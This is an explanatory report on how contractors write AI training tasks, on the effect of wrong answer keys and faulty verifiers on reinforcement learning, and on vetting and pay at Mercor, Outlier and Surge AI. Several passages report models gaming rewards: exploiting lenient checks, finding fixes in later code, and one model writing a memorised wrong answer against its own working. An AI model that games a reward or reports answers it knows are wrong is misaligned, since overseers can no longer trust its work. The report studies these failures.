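# Quality control over the experts who write AI training tasks and rubrics

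## How expert-written training tasks are made and how they go wrong

Companies that develop AI models pay doctors, lawyers, mathematicians, programmers and other specialists to write tasks for training and testing those models. A task may be a question with its correct answer, or a piece of simulated office work with a program that checks the result. Demand for these tasks grew quickly once developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, a method of training by scored trial and error. The scores depend on what the specialists wrote, so a model can learn a specialist's mistakes.

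Large language models are programs that produce text one fragment at a time. A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts a task several times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the older form of the method, the score came from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Where the subject allows, newer recipes check the work directly, using a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe this recipe as the basis of most openly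 published reasoning models.

A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

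### From laboratory to training run

Task authors, the people who write the tasks, deliver them in several forms. The simplest is a question with an answer key, the answer or reference solution that a program uses to mark the model's output. A more elaborate form is an environment, a simulated workplace or computer system in which the model acts, together with tasks and a verifier, the program or test that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded. In one example, the model must use a copy of Airbnb's website to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The example comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Much professional work has no single right answer, so the author instead writes a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted,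 that a grader (usually another language model) applies to the answer.

A laboratory that wants its model to improve at some kind of work can write tasks in-house, which saves the vendor's margin and keeps its priorities confidential, or buy them. Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell environments, as do start-ups that build only environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though complex software tasks can, rarely, cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive use costs roughly four to five times as much.

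The vendor then recruits authors and pays them, commonly by the hour, though the buyer's terms can affect them directly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project whose client cut the time allowed for each task, after which contractors lost pay on work that ran over. The Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers called the buyer only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for, which must make it harder for an author to judge which ambiguities matter.

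Larger projects split the work further. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, is on a team of 40 that writes social-work assignments from invented cases, as she describes in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. One assignment supplies interview notes, school records and a medical report, and asks for a primary-school pupil's developmental history. A separate team reviews the model's answers. Here, "reviewer" means someone who checks another author's task, before or after the buyer accepts it.

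Whether a task is accepted usually also depends on how often the model solves it. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Under GRPO, a task that every attempt fails produces no training signal, and it may also be impossible. One founder would make an exception if a second expert had solved the task without seeing the author's answer, a check known as an independent solve. A laboratory may also discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

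These thresholds limit waste, but they are weak evidence that a task is correct. One success in 64 attempts shows only that the verifier accepts some answer, which may be wrong. A model that solves a sound task 2% of the time will also fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time. Buyers push authors towards tasks this difficult. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the trade, experts write problems hard enough to make the model answer wrongly. A rule that accepts only such problems (a model-failure filter) also lets through problems that the model "fails" because the key is wrong.

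Builders told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking that they did the work themselves rather than pasting in a language model's output. One founder said the industry's main bottleneck is maintaining quality while scaling up. Interviewees also worried about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding the fix in a later version of the same software project. Founders who sell quality have a reason to describe it as scarce, and the interviews include no count of flawed tasks. But their concern makes economic sense. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy.

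### Kinds of flaw

A flawed task has a wrong answer key, ambiguous or incomplete wording, or a verifier that rejects good work or accepts bad work. In an invented example of a wrong key, a pharmacist writes: "A patient weighing 80 kg needs 0.5 mg of a drug per kilogram. The vial contains 10 mg per millilitre. How many millilitres should the nurse draw up?" The patient needs 40 mg, so the answer is 4, but the pharmacist misplaces a decimal point and enters 0.4 in the key.

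Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task whose correct answer is 4. Six answer 4, and two make the same slip and answer 0.4. With the right key, GRPO gives each correct attempt a value of +0.58 and each slip −1.73. If the key is wrongly set to 0.4, the signs reverse, so each correct attempt gets −0.58 and each slip gets +1.73, and training makes the slip more likely. If the key is 0.4 but none of the eight attempts gives that answer, they all score zero and the task only wastes computing.

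The other flaws can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. If the pharmacist leaves out the strength of the vial, the question has a missing assumption, and a solver who assumes a different common strength loses the reward. If the question says "0.5 mg per kilogram daily, in two doses", it is ambiguous, because the nurse might be drawing up one dose or the whole day's supply. A verifier that accepts "4" but not "4 ml" is over-strict, and one that accepts any answer containing the digit 4, such as 40, is over-lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a public coding test, sorts the test's flaws in much the same way and adds the misleading prompt, which points the model towards the wrong behaviour.

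Real cases often combine several of these problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks built from bug reports and code changes in open-source software. One task asks the model to add a warning about an outdated feature but doesn't specify the wording, and the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the original programmers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four of the others failed only because their wording differed, so the training signal rewarded guessing the sentence over doing the task.

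Anthropic has also found wrong answer keys in its private training data. The system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a task that asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded 48 more highly. In the published transcript, the model repeatedly works out 24 and then writes 48, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity pointed to a memorised answer. Anthropic often saw this kind of wavering on tasks with wrong keys, but did not report how many there were.

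### What flawed tasks do to training

Wrong keys, missing assumptions and over-strict checks mainly produce false negatives, which are correct answers that go unrewarded. Over-lenient checks produce false positives, which are wrong answers that are rewarded. If these errors fall at random, and the check rewards a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%, the gap is 0.7, and the model still learns, though more slowly. If the gap is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

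Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they compare that errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, the check also rewarded any response containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound check. When a faulty trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Experts' habits can also produce errors that follow a pattern. For example, a rubric author who always awarded points for "see a specialist" would train the model to add the phrase.

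The effect of ordinary mistakes is less settled. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested it by replacing a share of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of keys wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models withstood 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, but its figures for mathematics are fairly similar. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were.

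Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. They drew 600 training items at random from BIRD, a public collection of English questions paired with database queries. One team member proposed corrections and a second verified them; 372 items (62%) needed correcting. Models trained on the original items were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in coding. A small model trained on 512 audited tasks solved 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points more of two test sets than the same model trained on 512 unaudited tasks of matched difficulty. The comparison used three training runs per task set, and the results of individual runs overlapped on each test. Dropping only the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. Those tasks had supplied very little of the training signal, and the flawed tasks that the model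 sometimes solved stayed in the set. The audited set may have done better because it had fewer of these misleading tasks, or because correct answers could earn the rewards on its hardest tasks. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Error rates and their denominators

An audit is a separate check of tasks that have already been accepted. Its error rate is the number of tasks found flawed divided by the number examined, and both numbers depend on the auditor's choices.

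An error rate depends on which tasks are counted, and their difficulty matters most. In Zhang and colleagues' training sample, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Never-solved tasks made up 15% of that sample but 54% of the pool from which it came. At those rates, about 28% of tasks would have this flaw in a set with the sample's mix, and about 49% in a set with the pool's mix. An error rate measured only on tasks that models fail will therefore look much worse than one measured on a whole collection, even if the same people wrote all the tasks.

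The number of defects an audit finds depends on what the auditors count and how much proof they require. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher's final judgment, found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in SWE-bench Pro, and experienced software engineers found 249. Both reviews looked closely only at the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged, so neither would have caught a flaw the filter missed. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of several test sets, counts a verifier as defective only when running a concrete answer exposes the fault. Auditors also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues relied on two language models, backed by executed code, and when two of the human authors checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts, both agreed with the flag in 33 cases.

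*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public training set, accepted a wrong program. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

| Set | Purpose | What counted as a flaw | Flawed tasks | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | training | test rejects a correct fix | 1,091 of 2,001 (55%) | Zhang and colleagues |
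| BIRD, random sample | training | item needs correction | 372 of 600 (62%) | Zhu and Kang |
| R2E-Gym, small sample | training | test accepts a wrong program | 4 of 16 (25%) | Rajan |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | testing | any breaking flaw, in engineers' judgment | 249 of 731 (34%) | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks that run without a display | testing | verifier accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one | 27 of 82 (33%) | *Veritas* |

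The rows do not rank the sets, since each audit looked for something different.

### Public test sets and private training sets

Most published error rates describe test sets, because outsiders can obtain them. A test set is useful only if many developers run it, so its makers usually release at least part of it, and anyone can then check the answer keys. Laboratories keep their training tasks private because the tasks are expensive, sometimes exclusive, and reveal what a company is working on. Even vendors told Barber and Denain that they often do not know how a laboratory uses what it buys.

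A test-set error rate would hold for private training tasks only if people of similar skill wrote both under similar pay, deadlines and review, buyers screened both for difficulty in the same way, and laboratories left the flawed tasks in place after delivery. Outsiders cannot confirm any of this. Private sets could be cleaner because a laboratory sees many attempts at every task, and when a strong model's attempts agree with one another but not with the key, the laboratory has good reason to check the key. They could also have more errors, because rivals and academics cannot publicly expose mistakes in private tasks, and vendors must produce far more private tasks than test questions.

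The public training sets in the table only partly close the gap. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym draw their tasks from the history of open-source projects, whose programmers wrote tests for their own use, not to grade a model. BIRD used human annotators, so it is closer to commissioned work, but it covers a single skill. For the tasks that AI labs buy from companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, the public record consists mostly of individual cases, like Anthropic's triangle, with no count of how common they are.

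## Mercor: recruiting and vetting experts

Mercor supplies AI developers with professionals who write and check training tasks. It began in 2023 as a hiring service that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. Its founders, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, were 19-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area. According to 凤凰网, AI developers then asked so often for specialists who could produce training data that the company changed its business, though it kept the AI interview.

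Counts of Mercor's experts vary widely because they cover different groups. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* gives the company's own figure of more than five million people in its network. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report, says Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so most of the five million have probably never written a task. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, estimates that annualised gross revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $2 billion in June 2026.

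Mercor recruits experts including astronomers, psychologists, industrial engineers, lawyers, investment bankers, poets and comedians. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months, according to Fortune (2026). Its test of AI models, the AI Productivity Index, covers medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking.

Mercor adds a margin to the rate a client pays and earns nothing until an expert accepts a role, so it has a strong reason to place people quickly. It has a weaker reason to place careful people, because a flawed task costs Mercor money only if the buyer notices.

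### Finding applicants

Many applicants arrive through LinkedIn. Mercor compares each applicant's profile and résumé with the role's requirements, then emails strong matches a link to the full listing. It also keeps one listing open in each field. New projects start at short notice, according to Mercor's *Prompt Academy Fellowship is no longer accepting applications*, and the company recruits for them from the people who applied to these open listings. Anyone who refers a successful applicant can earn $250, which has contributed to the many adverts on LinkedIn that some readers take for a scam.

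Katya, a former journalist and content marketer who spoke to 凤凰网 under a pseudonym, found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work from a company called Crossing Hurdles. The link led to a Mercor page that asked her to turn on her camera for an AI interviewer named Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the tab, but returned weeks later, still unemployed, when a message invited her to apply. A specialist with a secure job would have had less reason to return, so this kind of recruitment may favour people who need the work, though they are not necessarily worse at it.

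The work may also differ from the advertised job. Katie Williams, who trained as a video editor, answered a listing for a video editor. Over the next six months, she wrote descriptions of what happened in video clips and rated the quality of AI-generated clips. Her editing experience was relevant to the ratings but much less relevant to the descriptions.

### The automated interview

Mercor screened applicants with software from the start because it had many applicants and few employees. When its annual revenue reached $50 million, it had only 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India, according to Contrary Research. By February 2025, it had helped employers evaluate more than 468,000 applicants. Interviewing that many people for 20 minutes each would take one person about 75 years of full-time work.

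Mercor's AI interview usually lasts 20 minutes, according to *AI Interview*, a help page for applicants. The software asks questions specific to the role, transcribes the answers and evaluates them for that listing. Some interviews cover the applicant's past work in depth, while others test language or reasoning. Applicants must keep their full face visible, and some must share their screen. They may use an AI model to check grammar but not to compose answers. They can retake an interview up to three times, and the result carries over to other applications that require it. Mercor calls the AI interview its "standard and only method" of screening. Katya, an applicant, thought that Melvin, the AI interviewer, had actually read her résumé because it asked about specific points in it.

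Bianet reports that AI interviewers on platforms like Mercor also count hesitations and words per minute, and are meant to judge how logically a person thinks from their cadence and pacing. Mercor mentions neither cadence nor pacing on its help page, so the description may fit other platforms better. Scoring pacing would favour fluent speakers, even though a halting speaker can still write a clear question.

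An interview can show that someone does not know the subject, but it reveals much less about whether they can write a question with one checkable answer. The pharmacist in the earlier example, who entered 0.4 in the answer key instead of 4, could have explained dosing well in a 20-minute interview.

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the screening is accurate, because random selection could produce the same rate. Suppose one applicant in ten can write sound tasks, and the interview passes 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, 80 good authors and 180 poor ones would pass, so only 31% of those passing would be good. A second, equally accurate screen would raise that share to 64% if it tested something the interview had not.

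Those rates are invented. Mercor's help page gives no real ones and cites no study of whether people who score higher in the interview write better tasks. The company is well placed to run one, since it holds the scores and can see which tasks its reviewers approve. But it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, and scores among those who passed may be too similar to predict much, even if the interview works well. A fair test would include some low scorers and use a stricter measure of quality than a reviewer's approval, such as independent attempts to solve each author's tasks.

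Alignerr, the expert network of the data-labelling company Labelbox, screens somewhat differently. It offers an interview with its AI interviewer, Zara, only to people whose profiles already meet its requirements, and it skips this interview for some specialisms. It also selects some people for interviews with a human, based on the experience they listed at registration. According to Arya's help-site article *Can I retake an interview or assessment if I had technical issues?*, support staff can reset a general AI interview after a technical fault but cannot reset a labelling assessment. Allowing only one attempt gives people less chance to raise their scores by learning the format, but it can also exclude a good author who has a bad day.

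### Identity and credentials

Before joining a project, each person must photograph a government-issued ID and record a short video of their face for Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Most people repeat this each time they accept a new offer, according to Mercor's *ID Verification*. The check is good evidence that the person accepting the work is the person on the ID, but it doesn't show who later does the work or what that person knows.

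Mercor's own pages don't make clear whether anyone confirms a degree or a licence. In the summary of *Background Check*, Mercor promises "identity, credential, and criminal history verification". The steps that follow cover identity, criminal records, sanctions lists, lawsuits that suggest fraud or malpractice, watchlists and, sometimes for jobs in finance and law, professional disciplinary databases. None of them involves checking with a university or a former employer. Yet on its identity page, Mercor says the background check covers employment and education history. In its answers to common questions, it names only a criminal check and a search for adverse media coverage.

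The depth of the background check varies by country. In Kuwait and Namibia, for example, it is a search of public sources for sanctions, terrorist watchlists, media reports and political connections. Two outside firms, Certn and Zinc, run the checks, and Mercor withdraws its offers to anyone who fails. A pass is valid for five years, and Mercor reuses it for later projects that need the same type of check. As a result, Mercor might not learn for years that a regulator has disciplined a lawyer who passed.

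A confirmed degree shows that someone learned a subject, perhaps long ago, and a clean disciplinary record shows only that no regulator has punished them. These checks help exclude impostors, but they don't show whether a real specialist notices when a question has two reasonable answers.

### Paid trials

Before making an offer, Mercor may give a candidate a paid work trial, a task like those on the project that typically takes four to six hours. The candidate works alone, in one sitting or several, and the project lead judges the result. Mercor pays each person for only one trial. It pays rejected candidates too, but can withhold the money for incomplete or careless work. It does not give candidates individual feedback, so someone who wrote an ambiguous question may never learn why it failed. Not every expert appears to do a trial. Katya describes going from interview to job offer to writing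 questions, and does not mention one.

A trial that involves writing a question and its rubric can show whether the wording is clear and whether the answer is checkable. But each task on Katya's project took hours, so a candidate might finish only one or two in a trial. An author whose tasks are flawed 30% of the time would still write two sound ones 49% of the time, compared with 81% for an author with a flaw rate of 10%. Two sound tasks are therefore only weak evidence that a candidate has the lower flaw rate, even if the project lead catches every flaw. A lead who reads the author's solution before trying the problem may accept a wrong answer key because the reasoning looks plausible. Candidates also know they are being judged and may take more care than they will a month later.

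Mercor also offers some training in this skill. An earlier advert, reposted as HenryHire's *Rubric Academy Fellowship at Mercor*, described a paid course in pairing prompts with rubrics, and people who completed it became eligible for projects. Mercor's *Rubric Academy Fellowship* makes the course optional. Some training makes sense because a doctor or banker may never have written a marking scheme. But a course that everyone can finish would not separate good authors from poor ones unless Mercor also marked the exercises.

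### Assignment, review and removal

People who have passed the screening can receive work without applying again. When someone's interview results, assessments, skills and availability fit a listing, Mercor shows their profile to the hiring team, which can make an "Instant Offer". This saves time, but any error in the first screening carries over to later projects.

Within days of her first assignment being suddenly cancelled, Mercor offered Katya a second, rating chatbot conversations. Many of them seemed to involve people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. An online briefing would start 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. Her interview had drawn on her résumé, but a career in journalism and marketing is weak evidence that she could judge conversations with language learners.

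Many projects run on RL Studio, software in which Mercor's experts work as writers or reviewers. A writer prepares a task's prompt, any input files and a rubric. A reviewer then claims the task and approves it or returns it with comments. Some projects add further stages of quality control. Mercor tells newcomers to work on one task at a time until a reviewer approves the first, unless their project lead says otherwise. This sensible safeguard takes little effort and stops someone who has misunderstood the instructions from repeating the mistake across a batch. Mercor's guide to the software contains no instruction for reviewers to solve a task before reading its answer, though individual projects may set their own rules.

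The guide also leaves out how a writer becomes a reviewer. One possible route is Mercor's *Quality Control Academy Fellowship*, an optional course for people who want to audit others' tasks and rubrics. Mercor also recruits directly for similar work. In a listing that PitchMeAI reposted as *Want to get hired at Mercor?*, it sought people who could spot inconsistencies in drafts, and preferred those who had written assessments or designed courses. Applicants had to complete an interview, a form and a four-hour paid trial. Experience of writing assessments seems a better qualification for this work than professional standing alone, since an eminent surgeon may be a poor judge of wording. Mercor also lets teammates endorse one another in weekly surveys and at the end of projects. An endorsement is useful evidence of accuracy only if the teammate has checked the other person's tasks.

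Mercor removes people from projects for breaking its rules or performing poorly. The signs of poor performance are missed deadlines, and bad communication combined with weak work or repeated revisions. A project lead may first set a trial period with specific expectations. The system depends on reviewers noticing mistakes. If a wrong answer key passes review, its author isn't asked to revise it and looks reliable.

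Projects often end for reasons unrelated to anyone's performance. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reported that Mercor closed Musen, a project with thousands of workers, in November 2025. When a project ends, its lead can pass on what they learned about which authors are careful only if Mercor keeps a record of it.

### Misconduct and the data breach

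Mercor requires people on projects to install time-tracking software. A company spokeswoman quoted by the Journal said the software is meant to show that they are working during paid hours and are not using AI to evaluate AI, which some had done. Under Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*, the company also monitors project activity for other breaches of its rules, including impersonation, shared accounts, people who run several accounts, and work by anyone other than the hired expert. The rules do not show how often Mercor finds these kinds of fraud.

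If a licensed doctor passed the interview and then let someone else use the account, the licence, interview and trial would not be evidence about the person doing the work. Monitoring addresses this risk better than another interview would, but it is less useful for judging the quality of a task. It may even discourage care, because Mercor looks for long idle periods while the timer is running, and an author who spends half an hour checking an answer on paper could appear idle.

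Contractors filed at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor in 2026 after a data breach involving a third party, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The breach allegedly exposed records from this vetting and monitoring, including recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. One suit accused Mercor of breaking federal rules by sharing applicants' background checks with partners, according to an account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

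These are allegations, and they concern privacy more than task quality. But the breach could also weaken vetting, because someone who obtained a recording of an expert's face, voice and answers could use it to impersonate that expert on another platform. The screenshots might also show unpublished tasks and their answer keys. If those spread, a model could learn the answers in advance, and a buyer testing it on the same tasks would overestimate its ability.

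## Outlier and Surge AI: pay, deadlines and careful work

The way a vendor pays its task writers affects how long they spend on each task. Much of the public evidence on this concerns Scale AI and its rival Surge AI. Scale AI, a San Francisco firm in which Meta holds a 49% stake, runs the Outlier platform. More than 900,000 freelancers produce training data there, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Surge AI, which runs the DataAnnotation platform, has hundreds of thousands of workers, according to Dagens PS. Information about pay at both companies comes mostly from job adverts, interviews and lawsuits, so it probably over-represents people with a grievance.

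### Hourly rates and unpaid hours

Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States. A cardiologist, for example, devises difficult heart cases, checks reports written by AI and ranks a model's answers. The platform offers at most $12.50 an hour for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These figures come from Julián Posada, a Yale researcher whose essay Infobae covers in *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). AFP reported that Outlier's rates for experts in biology, Malay or programming in Spanish ranged from $30 to $50.

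Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings. A New York journalist received four recruiting messages for Outlier within weeks, offering between $21 and $40 an hour, according to Inc.'s *‘It’s a Scam.’ Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI’s Subsidiary*. Workers told the Guardian that the rates were lower once they had committed, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026). The adverts quote an hourly rate, but *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes Outlier as paying by the task. Both can be true if the platform limits the time it will pay for. For example, a task at $40 an hour with a 90-minute limit would pay at most $60, however long it took.

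*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, gives a detailed second-hand account of mathematics work on Outlier. A friend of circe's, R, took the work to help pay for his degree in Britain. After two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar, he wrote problems with a single final answer. When the model's reasoning went wrong, he marked the first faulty line, corrected it and let the model continue, often three or four times per problem. Other mathematicians had to approve every question and answer. The advertised $50 an hour applied only to writing problems. Half the tasks Outlier assigned were reviews of others' questions, at $25 an hour, so someone who split their time evenly would average $37.50.

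The lower rate for reviewing is a problem, because a reviewer may be the last person who could catch a wrong answer key. A mathematician who can earn $50 an hour by writing has little reason to spend long on a $25 review. R also earned nothing when the model solved his question quickly, so an hour of work could go unpaid. That risk has probably grown. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour.

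Contractors can also go unpaid while they wait for tasks. The contractor whose client cut the time for each task told Bianet that the project's workforce tripled at about the same time. New tasks disappeared within seconds, and her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. When authors cannot get answers about an unclear rubric, they have to guess, and they may interpret it differently.

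Outlier has also paid for speed directly. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the Paris research collective DiPLab, said workers had told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task. These were presumably simple ratings or labels, since writing 200 sound mathematics problems in a day isn't feasible. But even a rating takes some thought, and a bonus of 50 cents to a dollar per task encourages workers to rush.

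Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier's terms let it hold payments while it investigates a task, and withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation. It can also close an account without notice for any reason. When Outlier closed R's account, it told him it could not give details of the violation.

### The lawsuits and the companies' replies

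Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker in California, sued Scale in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse payment for work that ran past a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that workers who questioned their pay on the company's Slack lost access to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). A month later, Rogowicz, another former Outlier worker, alleged that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five, partly because Outlier did not pay for time spent on training and reading instructions. If that is true, Outlier gave its task writers a reason to skim the instructions that explained what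 makes a sound task.

The legal question in these cases is whether the workers were employees. California presumes they were unless the company proves three things: that it did not control the work, that the work fell outside its usual business, and that the worker ran an independent business of the same kind. Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and paid training. A company that owes wages for every hour cannot so easily leave an author unpaid for the extra time a slow check takes, though it can still set targets and dismiss people who miss them.

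Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's case. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were contractors. The fund covers people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million of the fund. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae.

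The federal Department of Labor also investigated Scale and dropped the case on 9 May 2025, which does not show that Scale obeyed the law. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that on the same day Chloe Agape, a former worker in New York, sued Scale and HireArt over unpaid wages. Two months earlier, a Scale spokesperson had said that regulators and others misunderstood the company's work, and that it offered Americans "flexible work opportunities".

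Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II brought similar claims against Surge AI in a California court in May 2025, alleging that it made annotators do unpaid training and set near-impossible time limits that cost them pay. Clarkson, the law firm that represents both him and McKinney, says workers had little or no control over their pay or deadlines. Surge did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. Bianet listed the claims as current in 2026.

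Mercor mostly advertises work by the hour, at an average rate it says is $111, and its disputes concern the rate and how hours are counted. When it closed the Musen project, it offered contractors a new one, Nova, at $16 an hour, $5 less than before, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. One designer said that Nova was the same work under another name. Mercor said some of the reported details were inaccurate and stressed that its projects are temporary. In May 2026 a plaintiff named White sued the company in a federal court in Texas, according to *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026). White alleges that Mercor treats more than 30,000 people as contractors even though it sets their rates, controls their hours and watches their screens, and that it deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked the judge to send the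 claim to individual arbitration. The court issued an order on that request on 12 November but had not published the text by 16 November.

In October 2026, when the privacy group noyb filed complaints about Outlier in four European countries, Scale denied that it hides pay rates. It said in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that contributors know their rates before they accept a task and choose to turn on the tool that records time and screen activity. But a worker who knows the rate may still find the time limit too short for careful work. Scale has admitted nothing about pay in these cases. When it closed its older platform, Remotasks, in Kenya, it said it had warned workers three weeks ahead, but later acknowledged that the warnings never reached them because of "operational errors".

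### What a per-task rate does to checking

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort among several activities, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding a measured activity makes the worker do more of it and, if the activities compete for the same time or energy, less of the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

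In the simplest version of the model, the employer can count one activity exactly and cannot see the other at all. The best rate per unit of countable work is the value of one more unit minus the value of the care it displaces. Suppose one more task is worth $300 to a buyer, but hurrying to produce it leads the author to skip checking worth $200 to the buyer. The best rate is $100. If the skipped checking is worth $300 or more, the buyer does best with a fixed wage and no payment per task. The model assumes that people take some care without extra pay, which seems realistic for doctors and mathematicians. A high rate per task gives them a reason to take less care.

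Outlier's quotas for image work show the same mechanism outside expert writing. Seven of the ten workers who spoke to the Guardian said they routinely searched social media profiles because they still had a quota to meet after using up the pictures that were easy to find. Some ended up looking through strangers' personal albums. The platform could count images but had no equally simple way to check whether they were suitable to take.

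It is easier to count the tasks an author finishes than to tell whether their answer keys are right. An author might, for example, need 90 minutes to write a chemistry problem and could spend another 30 solving it again from scratch to check the key.

| Pay | Without the check (90 minutes) | With the check (120 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per task | $60, or $40 an hour | $60, or $30 an hour |
| $40 an hour, paid for at most 90 minutes | $60, or $40 an hour | $60, or $30 an hour |
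| $40 an hour, no limit | $60, or $40 an hour | $80, or $40 an hour |

An hourly wage with a time limit therefore works just like a rate per task for anyone who reaches the limit. Under either arrangement, the check takes half an hour, in which the author could have earned $20 on the next task.

The check might still pay for itself if it prevented a rejection. Suppose one in five of the author's tasks has a flaw, reviewers catch a quarter of the flaws, and a rejected task earns nothing. The check then saves an average of $3 per task (20% × 25% × $60). Even if reviewers caught every flaw, it would save only $12, so an author who cares only about money would skip it.

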